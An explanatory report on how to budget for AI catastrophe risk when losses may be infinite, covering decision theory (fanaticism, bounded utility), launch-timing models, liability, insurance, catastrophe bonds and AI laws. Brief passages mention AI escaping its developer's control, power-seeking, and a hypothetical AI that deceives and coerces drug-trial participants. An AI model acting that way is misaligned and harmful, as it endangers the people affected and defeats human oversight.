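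The philosopher Bradley Monton replies in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that people have to reassess their plans as they learn more. Someone whose coin lands tails faces the original choice again, with the same reason to try to believe. This may answer the coin-toss objection, but it doesn't help a safety planner, because every budget still has an infinite expected loss however often the planner reassesses.

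### Ranking budgets when every expectation is infinite

A 1% chance of extinction is better than a 5% chance, so philosophers have looked for rules that preserve this judgment. Hájek discusses a simple rule from George Schlesinger, which says that when several actions have the same infinite expected value, one should choose the action with the best chance of the infinite prize. A safety planner following this rule would choose the budget that leaves the lowest chance of extinction.

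Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, agrees with Schlesinger's rule but thinks it needs a theory to support it. The usual case for maximizing expected utility rests on a theorem about consistent preferences. Under one of the theorem's axioms, continuity, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. If A is infinitely good, no such gamble exists, because any chance of A is better than B.

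Bartha drops continuity and measures value by ratios. To compare A with B, the planner picks a base point Z that is no better than either. A is infinitely valuable relative to B if the planner would rather take any gamble between A and Z, however small the chance of A, than get B for certain. The planner scores each outcome relative to the best one available and chooses the action with the highest average score.

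To apply this to a safety budget, let Z be extinction, which scores 0, and let the best outcome be survival with no money spent, which scores 1. Survival after spending $90 billion also scores 1, because this planner wouldn't accept even a tiny extra chance of extinction to get the money back. The average score of a budget z is therefore 1 − S(z, v), which in the worked example is 0.95 for $10 billion and 0.99 for $90 billion.

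Bartha's method ranks the budgets sensibly, but the score keeps rising with z. Under this method, a safeguard that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9999999% is worth buying. Cost matters only when choosing between budgets that leave exactly the same chance of extinction.

Hájek describes another repair that replaces ∞ with an infinite number from John Conway's surreal number system, which extends ordinary arithmetic to infinite and infinitely small quantities. If ω is such a number, ω/2 is smaller than ω, so tossing a coin for salvation is worth less than trying for it outright. Gordon and Loeb's condition for the best budget now has a solution. With a loss of ω billion dollars, the best budget in the worked example is

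z* = √ω − 10 billion dollars.

Replacing ω with 1,000 gives the familiar $21.6 billion. But √ω is larger than any finite number, so a planner with a finite budget should spend all of it.

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory subtracts one option's value from another's in each possible state of the world, then averages the differences. Colyvan's example compares the St. Petersburg game with the Petrograd game, which pays $1 more however the coin lands. Both games have infinite expected payoffs, but the average difference is $1, so Petrograd is better by that amount. The theory requires each outcome to have a finite value, so it is better suited to a random loss with an infinite mean than to extinction valued at minus infinity.

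Colyvan's rule puts a finite price on some safeguards. Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of happening, always costs at least $1 trillion and has an infinite average cost. A backup system that reduces the loss from the failure by $50 billion is worth 10% of that, or $5 billion, however heavy the tail. A safeguard that prevents some of the failures saves their entire loss, which is infinite on average, so the rule favors prevention at any finite cost, as does the percentile method that Chen and Wang describe. In *Making Ado Without Expectations*, Colyvan and Hájek conclude that neither Colyvan's theory nor Bartha's relative utility theory solves all the problems that motivated them.

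Even a planner who cares only about survival should not spend everything on AI safety. Past some point, more spending would leave a government with too little for food, hospitals and public order, and a society in collapse may be more likely to die out. The planner would still spend far more than Jones or Shulman and Thornley propose, and would set the budget without regard to people's comfort.

### A limit on how bad an outcome can be

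These problems disappear if there is a limit to how much better or worse one outcome can be than another. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in the 1960s that consistency requires such a limit.

1. For every n, there is an outcome with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. A gamble that gives the nth of these outcomes with probability 1/2ⁿ has an infinite expected utility, as in the St. Petersburg game.
2. Take an ordinary good outcome B and a worse outcome C. By continuity, there must be a probability p at which a p chance of the infinite gamble, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B.
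3. If p is above zero, the mixture has an infinite expected utility and is better than B. If p is zero, the mixture is just C, which is worse than B. No value of p works.

Ranking every possible gamble by expected utility, including gambles with infinitely many outcomes, therefore requires an upper limit on utility. The same argument applied to bad outcomes requires a lower limit. A planner can avoid these limits by never considering gambles with infinitely many outcomes, but a loss with an infinite mean is such a gamble.

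Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a related oddity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. Someone with unbounded utility who holds a St. Petersburg ticket would trade its result, whatever it turned out to be, for a second ticket that hasn't yet paid out, even though the two tickets were equally good to begin with.

If utility has a lower limit, the loss from extinction is finite and the budgeting formula works again. With S = v/(1 + 0.1z), the budget then depends largely on where the planner sets that limit. A maximum loss of $82,000 trillion gives a best budget of $9.0 trillion, the same figure that came from pricing everyone now alive, and a maximum a hundred times higher gives about $91 trillion. With the exponential function, the same change raises the budget only from $136 billion to $182 billion.

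A limit also changes how a planner treats risk. Suppose the harm from n deaths is

n/(n + 1 billion),

which approaches 1 as n grows. Four billion deaths then count as 0.8 and the death of all 8.2 billion people as 0.89. This planner would rather take an 80% chance of killing everyone, with an expected harm of 0.71, than accept the certain death of four billion people. The gamble has a far higher expected death toll, 6.6 billion.

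A planner near a lower limit on utility will accept a higher expected loss in order to gamble. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible. It is also the opposite of the risk aversion that led Gordon and Loeb to exclude catastrophes.

A limit also shrinks the difference between a catastrophe that leaves survivors and one that doesn't. Adding Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives to the 8.2 billion deaths raises the harm only from 0.89 to just under 1, so losing the future makes extinction about 12% worse than the deaths alone. Parfit thought it made extinction many times worse. A higher limit would widen the gap but also restore some of the sensitivity to vast losses that the limit was meant to remove.

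Events that nobody can influence may matter too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a choice about creating lives in our galaxy when a distant galaxy may already contain a great many. If total value is close to its upper limit, new lives here add almost nothing, so the right choice depends on what happens in a galaxy we can never reach. Likewise, if harm has a limit, a planner would have to know how much suffering the universe already contains before judging how bad another catastrophe would be.

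### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected utility theory. In their story, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living through the night.

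The paradox also applies to losses. The next table starts with a guaranteed loss of $1 billion. Each step makes the loss ten times as large and slightly less likely.

| Step | Chance of the loss | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $1 billion |
| 1 | 99.9% | $10 billion |
| 100 | 90.5% | $10¹⁰⁰ billion |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | $10¹⁰⁰⁰ billion |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | $10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ billion |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10²¹ | $10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ billion |

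Each step looks worse than the one before. If it is, and if "worse than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is worse than the certain loss of $1 billion. A planner should then pay $1 billion to avoid a loss that will almost certainly never happen. With a large enough starting loss, the same argument would justify paying any sum.

There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the conclusion, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The second is to deny that every step makes things worse. This is timidity, and it means that at some point even an unlimited increase in the loss can't make up for a slightly lower chance of it. The third is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Beckstead and Thomas don't favor this, but they concede that their arguments could reasonably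 make someone more confident in rejecting transitivity.

No real AI failure could cost $10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ billion. At $10 million per life, the lives of everyone now alive are worth about $10¹⁷ in total, and the sequence passes that figure within nine steps. But a finite loss can still make small probabilities matter a great deal. A risk-neutral planner who counts only living people should pay $1 billion to remove a one-in-82-million chance of extinction. If the planner also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, they should pay the same amount to remove a one-in-100-trillion chance.

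### Accepting or ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects it must either turn down trades that look obviously good or let remote events that the choice can't affect change which option is better. Wilkinson also argues that some people who reject fanaticism must rank two options one way while knowing that learning more would reverse their ranking, whatever they learned.

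Beckstead and Thomas's argument against timidity illustrates the first of these problems. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to change it so that it saves 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. The next change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the last machine is better than the first. A timid theory implies that, at some point in the sequence, saving many times more people doesn't make up for saving one fewer person in a rare case.

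Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic who accepts a few weak assumptions must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. They imagine a civilization that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It could build an excellent finite society, but a fanatical civilization would instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as its chances of success shrank. A safety planner who treats extinction as an infinite loss would likewise spend nearly everything to remove the last billionth of the risk.

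Planners also cannot easily escape fanaticism by being unsure about it. Suppose a planner gives 99% credence to a theory with bounded utility and 1% to one with unbounded utility. If the planner combines them by expected utility and prefers whatever both theories prefer, the planner's utility function must be a weighted sum of the two. That sum is unbounded because one part is unbounded, so the planner becomes a fanatic despite mostly rejecting fanaticism. Planners can avoid this by following only the theory they find most likely, but a small shift in confidence could then reverse all their decisions.

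Others would ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and Monton and Nicholas Smith have recently defended it. This gives a safety planner a finite budget even when the loss is infinite, because spending stops once the chance of failure falls below the threshold. The table shows how much this costs when the initial chance is 10%.

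| Ignore chances below | Budget with v/(1 + 0.1z) | Budget with exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $990 billion | $46 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000 trillion | $115 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $1 million trillion | $184 billion |

The budget now depends on the threshold as it previously depended on the price of the loss, and with the first function it is even more sensitive. Lowering the threshold from one in 1,000 to one in a million multiplies the budget by about a thousand, to almost nine years of world output, and nobody has a principled way to choose between those thresholds.

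The simplest version of this rule also depends on how the planner describes the risk. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and an AI system could fail in 10,000 separate ways, each with a chance of one in 2 million. The planner ignores every one, though together they amount to about a one-in-200 chance of disaster. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by applying the threshold to the combined chance of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, so that the 10,000 failures count, and by using the outcomes still ignored to break ties.

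With this repair, the amount the planner will pay still changes abruptly at the threshold. The planner will pay any affordable sum to slightly lower a probability of extinction that is just above one in a million, but nothing if the probability is just below that. Beckstead and Thomas point out that under such a rule, almost any increase in probability that crosses the threshold also outweighs any difference in the size of the outcome, so a chance of creating one life can be at least as good as a slightly smaller chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives.

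The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes the paradox less seriously. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that people can set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results, as they did for most of history. This advice is reasonable for a bet with the devil, but harder to follow when a government must decide between $10 billion and $100 billion, because setting the theory aside doesn't give the government another way to choose.

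### Whether the risk from AI is tiny

Most of these puzzles concern chances too small for anyone to notice, but current estimates of the risk from advanced AI are far larger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in a worked example. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that this is the chance of irreversibly losing control over AI if companies develop it at full speed, taking 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The median answer in the survey that Jones cites was 5%, and Ord put the existential risk from AI this century at 10%.

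These figures are all judgments, and they describe different events over different periods. They differ by a factor of 15, but even 5% is 50,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many leading experts, some independent of industry, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement is evidence that experts take the risk seriously, but it gives no probability and so doesn't support any particular estimate.

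The risk would also be far from tiny under proposed limits. The AI Futures Project suggests capping existential risk at, for example, 1% a month for each company. A company that stayed at the cap for 18 months would have about a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe. If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 59%. In Gan's own calculation, even a stricter policy that puts all computing power into safety research first leaves an 8% risk.

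Some philosophers doubt the arguments behind such numbers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the case that advanced AI will seek power, and notes that lower estimates of the danger would make other causes, such as global health and poverty, relatively more attractive. But even if the risk is much lower, the case for spending need not rely on fanaticism. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million and the planner counts only people now alive, at $10 million each. The expected loss is $82 billion. If $10 billion would still halve the chance, the best budget with S = v/(1 + 0.1z) is about $19 billion.

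Tiny probabilities come up when a donor asks what a single project achieves. In the worked example, the first $10 million of safety spending lowers the chance of failure by about one in 10,000. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the same sum lowers it by about one in a billion. A donor who ignores chances that small would fund nothing, although thousands of such projects together could cut the risk noticeably. It makes more sense to judge the whole program first, then each project's contribution to it.

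Other risks fit the philosophers' examples better. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) considers discoveries that might be unlikely but have enormous effects, and gives a very rough figure of 10¹³ lives lost in a hypothetical catastrophe, counting future people. A one-in-a-trillion chance of losing that many lives is an expected loss of ten lives, or $100 million at $10 million per life. Whether that is a good reason to spend $100 million depends on one's view of fanaticism. For AI, this question becomes pressing only after safety spending has reduced the risk to such low levels.

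### Other catastrophes with unlimited stakes

An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, each of whom might reward different behavior. A safety planner has a similar problem, because a pandemic or a nuclear war might also cause extinction. If extinction is an infinite loss, the argument for spending everything on AI safety applies equally to preventing pandemics or nuclear war.

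Bartha's method handles this quite well, because a planner who uses it maximizes the overall chance of survival. Suppose the planner has $100 billion to divide between AI and engineered pandemics, which have a 10% and a 3% chance of causing extinction, and that each risk falls with spending as in the worked example. The best split is about $68 billion for AI and $32 billion for pandemics, which lowers the risks to about 1.3% and 0.7%. At that split, the last dollar does roughly as much good whether it is spent on AI or on pandemics.

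The planner can find this split without putting a price on extinction because both programs prevent the same outcome. But the method gives no reason to set the total at $100 billion instead of $50 billion or $500 billion. It also works only if the losses are equally bad. If one disaster ends humanity and another leaves it under a permanent dictatorship, the planner must decide how two possibly infinite losses compare.

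### The cost of delaying AI

The benefits of AI could also be unlimited. If a planner counts extinction as an infinite loss and a successful AI as an infinite gain, the expected value of building it is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Often, though, the planner has counted the same infinite value twice. On this view, extinction is infinitely bad because it takes away an infinitely good future, which is the same future that AI might make possible. The planner can then compare how likely each option is to lead to that future.

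Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets infinite stakes aside and asks when people alive today would gain from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, because everyone will die anyway without much better medicine (about 170,000 people die every day).

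His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The model values the thousandth year of life as highly as the first. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If the technology would extend life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit falls to 33%. If it would make lives infinitely long, the limit rises to 100%, so people should accept any risk short of certain death. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that once one admits more exotic considerations, expected lifespans may be infinite with or without superintelligence, in which case the comparison has no answer at all.

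A choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom adds this by letting the chance of disaster fall over time. Let P be that chance, r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, m the yearly death rate without superintelligence and T the life expectancy after a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile until P falls to

(m − 1/T)/(r + m).

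With m at 2.5% and T at 1,400 years, a planner who starts with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should launch after less than four months, at a risk of 19.4%. Very slow safety progress also favors an early launch in most cases, because waiting reduces the risk only slightly. In many of Bostrom's cases, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

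The answer changes if the goal is for humanity to survive rather than for living people to live longer. Individual deaths no longer count against waiting, and the planner weighs safety progress only against the risk of extinction from other causes. The table uses the same 20% risk and the two yearly extinction risks that Stern and Ng suggested, and it assumes that safe AI would end those yearly risks.

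| Goal | Yearly hazard while waiting | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest lives for people now alive | 2.5% | 19.4% | Under 4 months |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% | 0.1% | 53 years |

The long waits depend on the assumption that safety work keeps progressing at the same rate for decades, which might not hold if AI development stopped. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier model of the same tradeoff, found that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent, and that selfish actors, who would die while waiting, should accept higher risks. This is a problem for safety because the people deciding when to launch may care more about their own lifespans than about distant generations.

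Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*, accusing Bostrom of leaving out the future generations that his earlier work emphasized. Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a high chance of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living for a thousand years, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

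Bostrom anticipated part of this. In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the analysis omits important factors and that a planned section on reducing existential risk might never appear. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret or military programs. Those dangers matter under either goal in the table, but they would have to be very large to shorten a 30-year wait to a few months.

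## What companies, insurers and regulators use in its place

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. A company that counts only its own losses therefore has a finite L, however bad the failure would be for everyone else.

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion faces the failure in the worked example, and the failure would cost society $100 trillion. S is still 0.1/(1 + 0.1z), but for the company L is only 400, so the condition for its best budget is

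4/(1 + 0.1z)² = 1,

and z* is $10 billion. A planner who counted the whole loss would spend $306 billion. The company's budget leaves a 5% chance of failure, compared with 0.3% under the planner's.

The company's budget stays at $10 billion whether the failure would cost $1 trillion or end humanity. A smaller company would spend less on the same system, and one worth $100 billion or less would spend nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the general point in Noema that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, making it larger doesn't affect the company's financial interests.

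Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such disasters to investors when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the losses could be more than insurers can cover. The founders write that they started the company in large part to avoid AI's dangers, so they may well spend more than the formula suggests. But the filing's purpose is to tell shareholders what could happen to their investment, and they can lose at most the price of their shares.

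### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to collect damages before a catastrophe happens, while the company can still pay. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

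Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system running a drug trial that deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the 100 victims therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

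The general formula is in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each plaintiff's punitive damages are

N × (C_P/C_T) × (E_P/E_A).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, here $2 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm the system was expected to cause. E_P measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this figure over all the compensable harms.

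The damages in Weil's example are large enough only if the trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a 10% chance of going wrong, the expected compensable harm was $1 million, not $10 million, and the formula gives each victim $200 million. The developer then has a 10% chance of paying $20 billion, so its expected payment is $2 billion, as Weil intends. Damages of $2 billion would have made the developer bear only a tenth of the risk.

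Punitive damages can cover only a limited amount of risk, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the expected loss is N and a near miss has probability p, the award has to be N/p. For a 10% chance of a $100 trillion failure, N is $10 trillion, or 25 times the value of a $400 billion developer. If a near miss was certain, that developer could pay the full award only if the chance of the failure was below 0.4%. If a near miss had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of the failure would have to be below 0.04%.

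Weil's formula also needs a finite price for the catastrophe, because an infinite one would make every award infinite. He suggests that a developer who created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction should pay a millionth of "the value of human extinction". At $10 million for each person now alive, the developer would pay $82 billion.

Weil concedes that the approach fails if catastrophes come without near misses, or if the cheapest way to prevent small harms does little to prevent large ones. US courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they resist awards many times larger than the compensation, which in his example is multiplied by 200. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would vary widely, so developers might consider it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

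Weil answers that every program to reduce AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But his formula removes much of that advantage, because N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system. The jury may use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise its estimate of them.

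### Compulsory insurance with a cap

In a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes rules for AI based on those for nuclear power. Developers would pay for a catastrophe whether or not they were at fault, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap what they owe and require them to insure the full amount.

The cap can exceed the company's own value because the insurer pays. If the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected payout, S(z, v)C, where C is the cap, the company minimizes the sum of that premium and its safety spending. The result is Gordon and Loeb's condition with L replaced by C. With a cap of $1 trillion, a company worth far less would still spend $21.6 billion on safety.

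Insurance encourages safety only if the premium depends on how safe the system is. Trout notes that the US government used to base nuclear operators' indemnity fees on each plant's maximum output, so operators could pay less only by designing a smaller plant.

Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce how much AI companies build without making them more careful. That depends on S. In the worked example, raising the cap from $200 billion to $100 trillion raises the best safety budget from $4.1 billion to $306 billion. Trout would be closer to right if developers quickly ran out of useful ways to spend money on safety. A $200 billion cap would also make the $400 billion developer less careful than it would be with no cap. Trout recommends setting the cap well above what developers could pay themselves, so it would have to rise as they grow.

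Losses above the cap fall on victims unless a government pays. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests covering AI catastrophes in layers, similar to those for nuclear power under the US Price-Anderson Act. According to the paper, insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the Act caps liability at the most insurance available to the nuclear industry. That limit therefore doesn't reflect how much an accident could cost.

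A cap lets insurers price a loss whose average is infinite. The part above the cap still has an infinite average, and a government that promises to cover everything takes on that part. Insurers need a limit for much the same reason as Gordon and Loeb. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) traces the requirement for a bounded maximum loss to the insurability criteria Berliner set out in 1982.

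Weil rejects the nuclear comparison because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He thinks capping liability makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing a catastrophe, because it removes the developer's reason to worry about the largest losses. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that the case for using public money to cover harm is weaker for private AI systems than for vaccines and renewable energy, whose benefit to the public helps to justify it. Many victims may also live in countries that have no power over the developer.

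For losses that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run. Officials would put a cost on each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities in a survey. To encourage honesty, respondents would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. Developers would also take the survey, but Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee.

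If the fee equals the expected loss, the company makes the same calculation as the planner. With a $100 trillion loss, it would spend $306 billion on safety and then pay a $316 billion fee for the remaining risk. The $622 billion total is more than the developer is worth, so it couldn't train the system unless investors expected the system to earn enough to justify the cost. That may be the right result for such a dangerous system. Setting the fee still requires a finite cost for each disaster, and Trout acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an existential one either. In that case, the fee would tax the risk without insuring anyone against it.

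### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes using catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors instead of insurers. Investors put up money, which a separate company holds in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them a yearly return. If a specified disaster occurs, the money goes toward the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand 10% to 14%, which covers that loss plus four to six times as much again. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of coverage. AI Frontiers expects the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

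Even $500 million is 0.0005% of a $100 trillion loss. Comparable markets are also small. The first catastrophe bond to cover US terrorism risk raised $67.5 million (Evans, 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*). As of September 2026, the main catastrophe bond market had produced no new cyber bonds that year (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*).

The bonds proposed in AI Frontiers are also meant to encourage safety, because a safer developer would pay investors less. But a developer paying $10 million a year would save only about $5 million a year by halving its risk, which costs $10 billion in the worked example.

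The price of the bonds could still be informative if investors disagreed with a developer about its risks, but it wouldn't give a precise probability. A yearly return of 12% implies an expected loss of 4% if investors demand the expected loss plus a premium of twice that amount, and 1.7% if the premium is six times the expected loss. The price also can't reflect the chance of extinction, since no investor would survive to bear the loss.

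| Arrangement | What limits the payment | What happens to losses above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | The company's value | Victims bear them |
| Punitive damages | The company's value and any insurance | The developer pays for the risk in advance, but only after a near miss |
| Capped liability with insurance | The cap | The government or the victims bear them |
| Catastrophe bond | The investors' money, at first up to $500 million | The developer pays until it is bankrupt, then victims bear them |
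| Government indemnity with a fee | What the government can pay | The developer has paid for the risk, but victims of the largest disasters get nothing |

### Rules that avoid the average loss

Safety regulators have long dealt with hazards that are hard to price, and several of their rules don't use an average loss. To compare these rules, suppose the loss from the failure in the worked example follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 trillion and an index of 1. The median loss is then $2 trillion, but the average is infinite, so expected-loss budgeting gives no answer.

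One approach is to set a maximum tolerable probability of failure. US nuclear regulators aim for less than one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year of serious damage to the reactor core. An AI developer with a limit of 1% would have to spend $90 billion to meet it, however large the possible loss. A regulator's limit is a condition that a company must meet before it goes ahead, whereas philosophers who ignore tiny probabilities use a threshold to decide which risks are too unlikely to matter.

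A probability limit deals better than the budgeting formula with risks that money can't remove. When 30% of failures got past every safeguard, the formula gave a smaller budget and left the system more dangerous. Under a 1% limit, the developer couldn't deploy that system, because no amount of spending could bring its risk below 3%.

A fixed limit on probability treats a $1 trillion failure and extinction alike, so some regulators allow a lower probability for larger accidents. Under British guidance, the risk of an accident that kills at least 50 people is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If a rule lowered the permitted chance only tenfold for every tenfold increase in deaths, with no upper limit on deaths, it would allow a risk with an infinite average number of deaths. A Dutch criterion for hazardous sites lowers the permitted chance a hundredfold for the same increase,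 which keeps the average finite.

A limit must also specify what it covers. If each of the roughly 90 US power reactors were exactly at the limit of a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be just under 1% a year. Likewise, a limit on each AI model allows total risk to rise as companies release more models.

British safety law requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the employer stops when the last dollar cuts the expected loss by only ten cents. That is the same as multiplying the loss, L, by ten in Gordon and Loeb's formula. The calculation allows for some aversion to risk, but it still requires a value for the loss. A planner who used the median loss of $2 trillion would spend about $131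 billion. Inspectors can apply the test without putting a number on the loss, but they may then disagree about what is grossly disproportionate.

A planner could also try to make the worst case as good as possible. This works badly for spending that only makes a failure less likely. The failure is still the worst case, and the money spent on safety adds to the loss, so the best budget under this rule is zero. The rule supports spending only if it makes the failure impossible or limits the damage. For a system that can never be completely safe, the rule usually means not building it, however large its benefits or small its risk.

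The last rule is to plan for a chosen percentile of loss. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. In the comparison, only one failure in 100 costs more than $100 trillion. A planner who uses that amount as L would spend $306 billion. The percentile loss is finite even though the average isn't, but the budget doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond it. It would be the same whether the worst 1% of failures cost $101 trillion or ended humanity.

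Applying the percentile to all outcomes, not only to failures, makes this worse. Once the chance of failure falls to 1%, the 99th-percentile outcome involves no failure, so the planner stops spending.

Financial regulators often deal with this weakness by averaging the losses beyond the percentile. That doesn't help when the mean loss is infinite. The losses below the percentile have a finite average, so the average of the losses above it must be infinite, however high the percentile is.

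| Rule | Best budget, S = 0.1/(1 + 0.1z) | Remaining chance of failure | Best budget, exponential S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own loss of $400 billion | $10 billion | 5% | $14 billion |
| Chance of failure no higher than 1% | $90 billion | 1% | $23 billion |
| Chance of failure no higher than 0.1% | $990 billion | 0.1% | $46 billion |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten, median loss | $131 billion | 0.7% | $53 billion |
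| Loss that one failure in ten exceeds | $90 billion | 1% | $46 billion |
| Loss that one failure in 100 exceeds | $306 billion | 0.3% | $69 billion |
| Best worst case | $0, or don't build | 10%, or none | $0, or don't build |

Every rule in the table gives a definite answer, but only because somebody has chosen a number or left something out. A stricter limit or a higher percentile can make the budget several times larger, much as a higher cap on the loss did when planners used an average. One practical advantage of a probability limit is that people who disagree about what monetary value to put on extinction may still agree that a 5% chance of it is too high.

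### What AI laws require

AI laws mostly define which losses are large enough to count. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

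New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

These definitions set a minimum loss but no maximum. Fifty-one deaths and the extinction of humanity both count as catastrophic, so officials don't have to put a dollar value on either. But the definitions give a developer no reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster. And because California counts each incident separately, a thousand incidents that each killed 40 people wouldn't meet its definition.

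SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set a maximum probability for those risks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic. The fine is far too small to make a company bear the expected loss, so the law depends mainly on publicity and on companies following their own frameworks.

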